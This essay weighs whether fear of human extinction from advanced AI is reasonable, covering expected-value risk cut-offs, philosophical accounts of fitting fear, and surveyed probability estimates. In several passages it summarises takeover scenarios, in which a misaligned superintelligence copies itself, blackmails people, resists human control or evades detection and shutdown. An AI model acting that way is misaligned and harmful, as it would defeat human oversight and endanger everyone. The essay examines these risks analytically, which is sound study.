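# Is It Reasonable to Fear Human Extinction from AI? Probability, Unbounded Stakes and Tolerance for Risk

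## What the disagreement is about

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. They mostly have in mind superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Other researchers think the danger is remote. Even people who take it seriously disagree about what follows from it. Some argue that extinction would be so bad that people should fear it however improbable it is. Others argue that superintelligence could also bring benefits or avert losses of comparable size, so the size of the possible loss cannot settle whether people should fear it.

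The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio holds a moderate version of the first claim. He told Fortune (2025) that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable". In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that experts may disagree about the probability and still agree that such a risk needs special attention. The philosopher Derek Leben gives the extreme version in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain. He requires the chance to be plausible to exclude far-fetched fears, such as the 2008 worry that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

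Leben then applies the same reasoning to not building superintelligence. Humanity might die out from some other threat that a superintelligence would have saved it from. If that is also plausible, both choices risk an infinite loss. Leben concludes that the two losses cancel, leaving only the finite benefits of AI to count, such as an end to disease and poverty. It is far from obvious that infinite losses cancel, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value, and one could equally conclude that the comparison breaks down. The second claim also has a version without infinities, in which the benefit is that people now alive would live much longer.

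In the best-known account of how AI could kill everyone, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), a superintelligence has goals that differ from human goals and capabilities beyond human ones. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that developers build a modern AI system by running an automatic process that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the system gives good answers, rather than by designing it part by part. This process selects for good behaviour, but nobody chooses the inner goals that come with it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to evolution, which favoured humans who liked sugar because sugar contains energy; humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains none. A superintelligence whose goals had missed human welfare in a similar way could kill people without hating them,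 just as people destroy orangutan habitat because they want the land, not because they hate orangutans. In a conflict with humans, it could copy itself, think much faster than they do, and pay or blackmail people to act for it. Nobody has shown that a superintelligence would outwit humans or that its goals would conflict with theirs, as IBTimes UK notes in *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. But Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the danger does not depend on a conflict of goals, because an obedient superintelligence could help a doomsday cult design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola.

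### How the argument developed

The form of the argument is much older than AI. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God because, if God exists, the reward for believers is infinite, while what they give up by believing is finite. The wager appears in his *Pensées*, published in 1670, after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, he left the work as unfinished notes, which may be why some passages are so hard to interpret.

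The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought stakes this large into the debate about technology. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) tried to estimate that potential. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could sustain ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling them is delayed.

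Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximise the total number of good lives should put safety before speed, even though this argument seems to favour building powerful technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices could plausibly speed up or slow down their settlement by years or decades, so raising the chance of settling them at all matters far more than settling them early. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since 1% of even one billion years is ten million. He noted an exception for someone who cares only about people who already exist. That person has to weigh safety against speed, because those people will die of old age if the technology takes too long. Bostrom restated the case for safety in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*,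 and returned to the exception more than a decade later.

Meanwhile, the worry had spread well beyond philosophy. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of three companies that were building the most advanced systems: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contains no probability and no demand to stop anything, which probably helps explain why so many people could sign it.

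Yudkowsky and Soares went much further in 2025, arguing that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods and calling for a global ban on advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replied that if nobody builds it, everyone dies as well, only more slowly, and he worked out how much risk people now alive might accept for the chance of much longer lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called this kind of acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. In September 2026 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, criticized a different gamble in *Suicidal Compassion*, warning that some people at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

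### The gamble in numbers

Extinction means the death of all human beings, leaving no human descendants. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. These definitions are about humanity, whereas Bostrom's 2002 definition is about intelligent life originating on Earth. If AI systems killed every human and went on to flourish by themselves, humanity would be extinct, but intelligent life originating on Earth would not be.

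The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses expected value to consider whether mathematicians should work on AI safety. If they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive. He reaches this figure without assuming infinite stakes or counting future generations. The values in an expected-value calculation are often utilities, numbers that represent how good each outcome is for the person or planner making the choice.

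Now take a very simple choice. The world can stay as it is, for certain, and the utility of that is 1. Or it can build superintelligence. If this succeeds, the utility is B, and if it fails, everyone dies and the utility is 0. Write p for the probability that everyone dies. The expected utility of building is then

(1 − p) × B + p × 0,

and this is greater than 1 exactly when

p < 1 − 1/B.

The right-hand side is the risk cut-off, the probability of extinction at which the two options are equally good in the model. At any lower probability, going ahead is better. The cut-off is about 33% if success would make the world 1.5 times as good (B = 1.5), 90% if it would make the world ten times as good, and 99.9% if it would make the world a thousand times as good.

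The calculation so far assumes that the status quo is safe, which is unrealistic. People would still face some risk of death or catastrophe if nobody built advanced AI, called the background risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world without advanced AI also ends with a value of 0, and that a successful superintelligence would remove this danger. Not building it is then worth 0.8, and the cut-off rises to 1 − 0.8/B.

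| Utility of success (B) | Cut-off with a safe status quo | Cut-off with a 20% background risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.92% |

Background risk matters when the benefits of AI are modest, but hardly at all when they are huge. Under the model, building AI is justified even with no other benefit (B = 1), whenever AI is less likely to kill everyone than the background risk is. Leben's second catastrophe has the same effect without involving infinities.

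Few people would accept a 90% chance of extinction, however large the benefit. Anyone who finds the result absurd has to say whether the model goes wrong in B, the zero, the probability or the rule.

B is a utility, so even huge material gains need not make it large. Most goods have diminishing marginal utility, meaning each further unit adds less than the one before. Bostrom observed in *Astronomical Waste* that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means, though he was less sure that the same holds for extra years of healthy life or greater mental powers. Utility may also be bounded, meaning it can never exceed a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling is twice the value of the present world, B cannot exceed 2 and the cut-off cannot exceed 50%. If utility is unbounded, the cut-off can come as close to 100% as one likes, even if no single outcome has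 infinite utility.

The zero matters because it fixes how much extinction costs. In the example the loss is 1, the whole value of the present world, while the gain from success is B − 1. What drives the result is the size of the gain compared with the loss, and one can write the cut-off for a safe status quo as

gain ÷ (gain + loss).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the cut-off is 50%, so even with benefits "of comparable size" the decision still depends on how likely the loss is. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, the cut-off drops to about 0.1%. As the loss grows without limit and the gain stays fixed, the cut-off approaches zero, which is the first claim in the dispute. If instead the gain grows without limit and the loss stays fixed, the cut-off approaches 100%. If both are infinite, the cut-off is undefined.

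The probability matters too, though how much depends on B. According to IBTimes UK, Soares puts the chance of extinction above 50% and Hinton puts it at 10 to 20%. With B at 1.5, Hinton's figures fall below the cut-off and Soares's is above it. With B at 10, even a 60% risk would fall below it.

Finally, one can reject the rule that people should choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Perhaps the worst outcomes deserve extra weight, or perhaps it matters who takes the gamble and on whose behalf. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, hints at the second concern. In its model, a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks.

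### Fear, caution and prohibition

Even an agreed cut-off would leave open whether it is reasonable to be afraid, whether it is reasonable to take precautions, and whether development should stop. Someone can say yes to any one of these and no to the others, though people often treat them as a single question.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it the patient has perhaps months to live. The patient can reasonably be frightened. It may also be reasonable to have the operation tomorrow, if no better surgeon is on the way and each day of waiting adds to the danger. The case shows that someone can have good reason to fear a risk without having good reason to delay taking it, though whether humanity is in the patient's position is a separate question.

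Caution without much fear is also common. Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety even though he did not share its founder's level of concern. He did not know how worried he ought to be, but the stakes were high enough that he wanted more people to think about the problem. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) takes a similar position on policy. It says that the danger is real and developers will have to deal with it eventually, but that other harms from AI are more urgent. Its claim that there was plenty of time was based on the AI systems of mid-2025 and now looks dated. Someone could still hold the general position if they had another reason to think the risk is small.

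An argument for prohibiting AI development needs more premises than an argument for fearing it. Soares wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems and redirect research towards specific uses, such as cancer research. A person could share his fear and still deny that the state may do this. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* appeals to the principle that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone might also support prohibition without sharing the fear, because they hold that a few companies have no right to risk everyone's life, even if the probability of extinction is too low to frighten anybody or to justify much spending on safety.

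Bengio's own conduct falls between these positions. He calls a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable and wants independent third parties to examine AI companies' safety methods. He has also founded LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million in funding, to build a safer kind of AI.

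## When fear is a reasonable response

Philosophers often judge an emotion by whether it suits its object, as sadness suits a loss and anger suits an offence. Fear suits danger, which Jonas Blatter (2025) defines in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear* as a probability, greater than zero but less than one, of harm to something valued. Danger is the formal object of fear, the property a thing must have for fear of it to be correct. If the harm cannot happen, there is nothing to fear. If it has already happened, sadness suits it better. Blatter suggests that a certain future harm calls for dread or despair, though he admits that this is more controversial.

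### Fitting, warranted and prudent fear

Fear is fitting if the danger is real, warranted if the person's evidence justifies believing that it is, and prudent if being afraid does them more good than harm. Fear can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Blatter describes someone who, through no fault of their own, falsely believes that they have won the lottery. Their joy is warranted but not fitting. Similarly, someone could have good evidence that AI might kill everyone even though the danger is not real. Fear can also be fitting but unwarranted, as when the danger is real but someone fears AI only because of a film they saw as a child.

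Fitting fear and warranted fear are harder to separate than these examples suggest. In another of Blatter's cases, a broker calls an investor to say that the stock market has just crashed, and the investor's phone dies before the broker can say more. The investor is afraid of having lost everything, which seems reasonable. Yet the investor knows that the money is either already gone or safe, so no real chance of losing it remains. If warranted fear required good reason to think that the fear is fitting, the investor's fear would not be warranted. Blatter's solution is to define warrant first. Fear is warranted if the person's evidence justifies taking the harm seriously as a possibility, and fitting if it would still be warranted given ideal information.

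Blatter leaves open how much ideal information includes, but he favours a standard that excludes the future, because if everyone knew what was going to happen, no fear would ever be fitting. A patient waiting for the result of a cancer scan is in much the same position as the investor, since the tumour is either there or it isn't. AI may be partly similar, because there could already be a fact, not yet discovered, about whether present training methods would give a superintelligence goals that are dangerous to people. Knowing that fact might move the probability of extinction close to zero or one. Nobody can now be sure whether fear of AI is fitting in this sense, but people can still ask whether it is warranted, and most disputes about whether the fear is "reasonable" are about the second question.

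The philosopher James Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, argues that the emotions people have reason to feel differ almost all the time from the emotions that are good for them. He calls anxiety "fitting" when it suits the world as far as the person can tell, so his argument concerns what Blatter calls warrant. On his account, anxiety is fitting for any bad outcome that the person's evidence leaves unsettled. There are an enormous number of these. A person might get cancer, lose their job, have a car accident or see their country go to war, and every news bulletin adds more.

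Fritz also thinks that someone who feels no anxiety about these things is making a mistake. He starts with anxiety that is too weak. Suppose someone learns of a significant chance of massive ecological disaster and feels only the twinge they would feel on seeing that their niece might stub her toe. They have underreacted. Feeling nothing is an even weaker reaction, so it can hardly avoid the mistake. One could reply that people only have to respond to what they are paying attention to, but this doesn't help much, because nobody can avoid noticing many bad possibilities.

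But anxiety is unpleasant, and it is mostly useful only when it leads people to find out more or take more care, which they can't do about most of the bad things that might happen. Fritz concludes that it would be bad for almost anyone to feel all the anxiety that their evidence supports. If he is right, showing that fear of AI is warranted does not show that anyone should spend their days afraid, because countless other fears are warranted too. People would be happier if they stopped worrying about AI, but that is not evidence that AI is safe.

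### How strong the fear should be

A fear can also be too strong or too weak for its object. The cases below help show what its strength should depend on. The probabilities are illustrative. The plane carries 200 people, the world has 8.2 billion, and, for simplicity, bad news from the scan means the patient will die.

| Case | Probability of the harm | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
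| Crash on a turbulent flight | 1 in 10 million | 200 | 0.00002 |
| Bad news from a cancer scan | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Asteroid that kills everyone | 1 in a million | 8.2 billion | 8,200 |
| Extinction from AI, lower estimate | 1% | 8.2 billion | 82 million |
| Extinction from AI, higher estimate | 20% | 8.2 billion | 1.64 billion |

How much fear a risk deserves depends on both its probability and its stakes. If only probability mattered, a 1% chance of rain at a picnic would deserve as much fear as a 1% chance of cancer. If only the stakes mattered, the asteroid would deserve as much fear as a 20% chance of extinction from AI, and nobody would have reason to feel relieved on learning that the risk from AI was only one in a million.

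The obvious alternative is the product of the two, shown in the last column. It rises when a harm becomes likelier or worse, as fear should. But fear cannot grow in proportion to expected deaths, because AI at 1% would then call for 8.2 billion times as much fear as the scan, more than anyone can feel. The product is also far higher for the asteroid than for the scan, yet most patients would fear the scan much more, perhaps because people fear mainly for themselves and those close to them. For the patient, the scan is ten thousand times as likely to mean death as the asteroid is. AI at 1% is as likely to kill the patient as the scan is to bring bad news, and it would also kill everyone they love.

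It is less clear whether fear needs a minimum probability. Blatter's definition, taken literally, implies that the turbulent flight deserves some fear, because one in ten million is more than zero. Yet he also writes that fear is not fitting when a harm is "as good as impossible", and he doesn't say how improbable that is. Fritz resists setting a numerical minimum. He imagines a compulsory lottery with a thousand slips of paper, in which the person whose slip is drawn must give away their most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement. Some anxiety seems right at odds of one in a thousand. He thinks some is still right at one in a hundred thousand, and invites anyone who disagrees to imagine a worse penalty.

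Fritz allows people to dismiss some possibilities outright, such as that Bigfoot will murder them tonight. One explanation he considers is that the evidence about Bigfoot differs in kind from the evidence in a lottery. A person in a lottery has only the odds to go on, and the odds are no reason to believe outright that their slip won't be drawn. An asteroid with a known one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth is like the lottery, so a very slight fear of it is reasonable. To dismiss extinction from AI as they would Bigfoot, a person needs a reason to rule it out, and anyone who gives it a 1% chance has not ruled it out.

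Fritz considers a compromise in which anxiety becomes obligatory only above some threshold that depends on both badness and probability. He tests it on a child playing with a dangerous toy that has a 5% chance of slipping and blinding the child in one eye. He thinks a person who watched this with perfect calm would be reacting wrongly, so the threshold can be no higher than that. If the threshold applies to probability multiplied by badness, a 1% chance that AI kills the same child passes it as long as death is more than five times as bad as losing the sight of one eye. The asteroid passes for that one child only if death is more than 50,000 times as bad, but it passes easily once the harm to everyone else counts too. So on this version, no probability is too low to fear if the harm is bad enough, and whether a risk passes the threshold can depend heavily on whose harm a person is expected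 to fear.

### Whether fear is a good guide

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear", which means using fear to find out what matters. People often do not notice how much they value something until they imagine losing it. Jonas also thought that when a technology might do irreversible harm, people should give the bad forecast priority over the good one, because they could not learn from the mistake and try again. But delaying a technology can also do irreversible harm, such as when someone dies waiting for a cure.

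A research project at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) takes up Jonas's idea. The project's description, *What is a Rational Response to Catastrophic Risk?* (2025), responds to the claim that ordinary people are too emotional to judge unlikely catastrophes and should defer to experts in cost-benefit analysis. It argues that the usual rules of cost-benefit analysis break down for catastrophes, and that non-experts' rough methods can sometimes do better. That may be true, but its only example is Jonas's own proposal, which it presents only as a possible one.

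The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is much more suspicious of fear. In 2002 he described probability neglect, the tendency of people feeling a strong emotion to think about how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 if the chance of the shock was 1%, and only $10 if it was 99%. When the threatened loss was $20 in cash, the answers were $1 and $18.

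The experiment used an imaginary electric shock, which is far less serious than human extinction, but it suggests a useful test. If someone would be as afraid of AI with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as with a 20% chance, they are neglecting probability. Fearing a 1% risk does not by itself show neglect, because Bengio can find a 1% chance of extinction unacceptable and still think a 20% chance is much worse.

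Sunstein's criticism is weaker against Jonas's first idea than against his second. A person can imagine extinction to find out what they care about, and then ask separately how likely it is. Giving priority to the bad forecast is riskier, because anyone can write a frightening forecast about almost any technology, and the more vivid it is, the less readers may think about its probability.

A related complaint is that people can only worry so much, so vivid stories about AI killing everyone could leave them less worried about dangers that are already here. Psychologists call this idea the finite pool of worry. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it for AI in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is decent evidence against the complaint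 as it applies to individuals. It doesn't show whether newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, neglect other problems when they take up the risk of extinction from AI.

Even if people have a limited capacity for worry, that only affects which fears it is prudent to have or to encourage in others. It doesn't show that the other fears are unwarranted, just as a doctor's decision to see one patient first doesn't show that the other patient is well.

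### Fear of what is different

Some critics think people fear AI mostly because it is strange. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He thinks people are "othering" AIs, treating them with suspicion because they seem different. In his view, part of this is prejudice and the rest is fear of change, which grows because people don't know what future AIs will be like.

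Hanson also argues that the danger is small. He expects change to be fast but mostly gradual. Many competing organisations would supply AIs, and law and competition would push them to make their AIs behave well. When an AI goes wrong, its makers and their customers usually bear most of the harm, which gives them reason to monitor and test it. The worst failures would then resemble a military coup or a manager stealing from a firm's owners, which are bad for those involved but rarely threaten the rest of the world. Over time AIs might come to hold more wealth than humans, and humans might no longer be at the centre of civilisation. Hanson notes that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position fairly, under the rules that now decide which humans run things.

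Blatter's account helps separate what is right in Hanson's argument from what is not. Blatter accepts that a fear can go wrong because the person values something they shouldn't, such as arbitrary power over others. If people fear only that humans will lose their privileged position, Hanson can ask whether they were entitled to it. He can't object to the fear of dying in this way, since there is nothing wrong with valuing one's life. Hanson also concedes that a coalition of AIs and their allies might one day seize most of the world's assets, leaving most humans dead, though he points out that human coalitions have done similar things and could do so again.

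The origin of a fear also doesn't settle whether it is warranted. Barrett Emerick's *Oppressive Fear* discusses a white woman who calls the police on a Black bird watcher after he asks her to leash her dog. If she was afraid, her fear was unwarranted because she had no evidence that he was dangerous. A fear of AI might also begin in prejudice, but someone who has examined the evidence and found a danger has a reason for it that the woman lacked. Hanson's diagnosis therefore depends on his economic argument that the danger is small. It explains why people are afraid anyway if that argument is right, but hardly matters if the danger is large.

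The economic argument can also be challenged. Hanson doubts that one AI could suddenly take over, because this would require three things that are each rare: very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that stay secret within one project. A commenter on *What are reasonable AI fears*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the essay, replied that the first two look quite correlated, because an AI that could improve itself might produce both. If each has a 10% chance and they are all independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. This rises to 1% if the first two always occur together and the third remains independent.

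The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a more personal answer in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written in March 2023 while he was working on safety at OpenAI. Fear of a superintelligence reminded him of the bullies and bureaucrats who had mistreated clever children, himself included. He had built his life around admiring people smarter than he was, and he did not want to fear a mind just for being alien and smart when it had not yet harmed anyone. He called this an emotional answer to an emotional question. It is hard to fault as an explanation of how he feels, but it is not a good reason to be unafraid. Like the charge of othering, it overlooks that a superintelligence might be dangerous, while a bully's victims are not. The lack of harm so far is not a good reason either, since the toy in Fritz's example has not harmed anyone yet.

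Aaronson also questioned the danger itself. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a mind far beyond Einstein's could care only about making paperclips. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would easily happen. He argues that education has improved what people want as well as what they can do, and that a mind that had mastered moral philosophy might come to question a goal of making paperclips. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Aaronson takes the thesis to claim more than it does. But a bare possibility would not make anyone very afraid, so Aaronson is right to ask how likely it is. His answer is weaker because its evidence comes from humans, who usually already have some sympathy for others when they learn moral philosophy, and nobody knows whether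 an AI would.

He estimated a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, twice the chance of bad news in the scan example. That is enough to warrant some fear, though perhaps not terror. In a later post on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he wrote that they had seen further ahead than he had, and that the least he could do was update his views.

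### Fear when nothing can be done

Most people have almost no influence over whether anyone builds superintelligence or how safe it will be, which might seem to make their fear pointless and therefore unreasonable. The philosopher Charlie Kurth holds a similar view. According to Fritz, Kurth thinks anxiety is fitting only if the person has reason to look into the threat further and take steps to reduce their exposure to it.

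Fritz answers with the case of someone whose loved one has just had an operation. The patient is now either healthy or irreparably harmed, with equal probability, and nobody can change the result, or learn it for the next five minutes. Anxiety is clearly fitting, though it will achieve nothing. It is also fitting but useless in the case of the child with the toy, because in Fritz's version an unbreakable barrier keeps the onlooker from reaching the child. He adds that an emotion's usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for calling it fitting. A very funny joke would still be funny if a billionaire offered someone a thousand dollars not to be amused by it. The cases are more persuasive than the principle, since Kurth could reply that the purpose of anxiety is to prepare people to act. But hardly anyone would tell the person waiting for news that their fear was a mistake, even if they told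 them it wouldn't help.

Fear requires an outcome to be uncertain, but it doesn't require the person to have any control over it. So someone who can do nothing about AI can still reasonably fear that it will cause human extinction, provided that their evidence leaves extinction open as a serious possibility, that they care about what would be lost, and that they would be less afraid if they learned that the probability was lower. Whether it is good for them to feel this fear often is a separate question. Fritz suggests that anxiety can be useful even to people who can't prevent what they fear, because it can improve their other decisions. For example, someone who is anxious about a stock market crash can't stop it, but they can spread their investments.

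Decisions of this kind are harder to find for extinction, because nothing a person saves or stores will be of use to them afterwards. Soares has said that he no longer saves for retirement. This may make sense for someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not. It would be a poor choice for someone who puts the chance at 1%, because on that estimate there is a 99% chance that AI does not cause extinction, in which case they may still need the money.

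## How likely extinction is said to be, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from well under 1% to near certainty. The spread comes partly from real disagreement and partly from people answering different questions.

### What the numbers refer to

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Its latest results, published in September 2026, use answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general question about catastrophe was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high answers. Across three versions of the question,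 about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more, while almost half put it below 10%.

None of these answers is about extinction alone. AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Someone who gives extinction a 2% chance and permanent disempowerment without extinction another 8% should answer 10%, and so should someone who gives extinction 10% and thinks disempowerment without extinction won't happen. Newspapers tend to drop this distinction. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers. It led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific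 American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts.

The difference could be large, because extinction requires that nobody survives anywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a catastrophe could kill billions and still leave survivors. It is hard to say how much lower the figure for extinction should be, since an AI that had taken all power from humans might later kill them too.

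In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people how likely AI was to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and how likely it was to cause human extinction by then. The median AI expert answered 12% and 3%. For superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, the figures were 2.13% and 0.38%. Both groups thought extinction several times less likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

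Some studies estimate the chance of catastrophes far smaller than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, a catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030 if things go on as they are. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so we can learn very little from these estimates about how likely it is.

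Some individual researchers have given much higher figures. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports one that Hinton gave in a BBC interview. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports one from the leader of a safety team at Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Three mathematicians at Chalmers University gave another in a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, reported in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others in that poll thought the risk was low, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to estimate it.

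| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Time span or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | Extinction | By 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | 3% | Extinction | By 2100 |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts (median) | 10% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None |
| Hinton | 10% | Death of all humans | Within a decade |
| Anthropic safety team leader | Over 10% | Death of all humans | Within a decade |
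| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None |
| Three Chalmers mathematicians | 60–80% | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control | By 2050 |
| Williams (reportedly) | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty | Death of all humans | If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

Company heads can give vaguer estimates. Amodei said at an Axios event in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going really badly, a phrase that could mean extinction or something much milder.

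The period each estimate covers, given in the last column, matters as much as the probability in the second. Hinton's 10% covers ten years. If every later decade were equally dangerous, the risk by 2100 would be about 54%. If the danger comes mainly when superintelligence first appears and then passes, the risk for the whole century might be barely above 10%. The median AI Impacts respondent was given no deadline, so someone could agree with the 10% and still think the next decade almost safe. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a LessWrong post, thought this was partly because one version of the question covered only the next 100 years.

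Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. Besides their argument about goals that nobody chose, they claim that nothing prevents AI from surpassing human ability and that a system able to rewrite itself won't keep the goals its developers tried to give it. But perhaps nobody will build superintelligence, or somebody will find better methods first. A person who is 95% sure that superintelligence built with present methods would cause extinction, and who thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build it that way, should put the chance of extinction at 57%. The book's title is therefore consistent with Soares's own estimate, which is only that extinction is more likely than not.

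### From two premises to a number

Splitting the question into parts makes an estimate easier to examine. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the philosophers think each could be false in two main ways.

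The first premise is false if science never finds a way to build such systems, or if humanity bans them. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, and both are hard to count on for that long. A scientific obstacle would have to last even if AI systems began to improve AI. They add that millions of merely human-level AIs running the economy and the weapons might be dangerous enough. A ban would have to hold even though each developer gains by continuing and everyone shares the risk. An accident might persuade people to support a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the use of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and hardly anyone proposes banning them.

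The second premise is false if powerful AIs have goals that give them no reason to destroy humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable the ones that do. The goals would not have to be good, since an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics might leave people alone. Cappelen and colleagues reply that it would still compete with humans for energy and materials, and might resist human attempts to control it. An AI that left for space would not solve the problem, because companies would build another that they could use. Even a small risk that detection fails adds up over time. A constant risk of one in a thousand each year would come to about 95% over 3,000 years.

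To calculate the chance that humanity is destroyed, they multiply together the chances that each of these four protections fails, supposing each time that the earlier ones have already failed. If each has an even chance of working, the result is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

Someone who puts more hope in the goals of AI than in scientific obstacles or a ban might give the four protections a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working. The result is then

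0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

| View | Scientific obstacles | Ban | Harmless goals | Detection and shutdown | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Most hopeful about goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Most hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

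The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. They think a chance of destruction below 5% is hard to defend. To get down to 5%, even someone who is 80% confident that scientific obstacles or a ban will save humanity would need to be 75% confident that harmless goals or detection would do so in the remaining cases.

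This is a useful way to find out where two people disagree, but there is some reason to doubt the 5%. "Destroyed" here includes near-extinction and a state in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. If half of these outcomes were extinction, the moderate optimist's chance of extinction would be about 3%. The result also depends on how many steps the author happened to choose, so giving each step an even chance is less neutral than it may feel. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for the same kind of danger has six premises, and someone who gave each of them an even chance would arrive at 1.6%.

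### Would powerful AI seek power?

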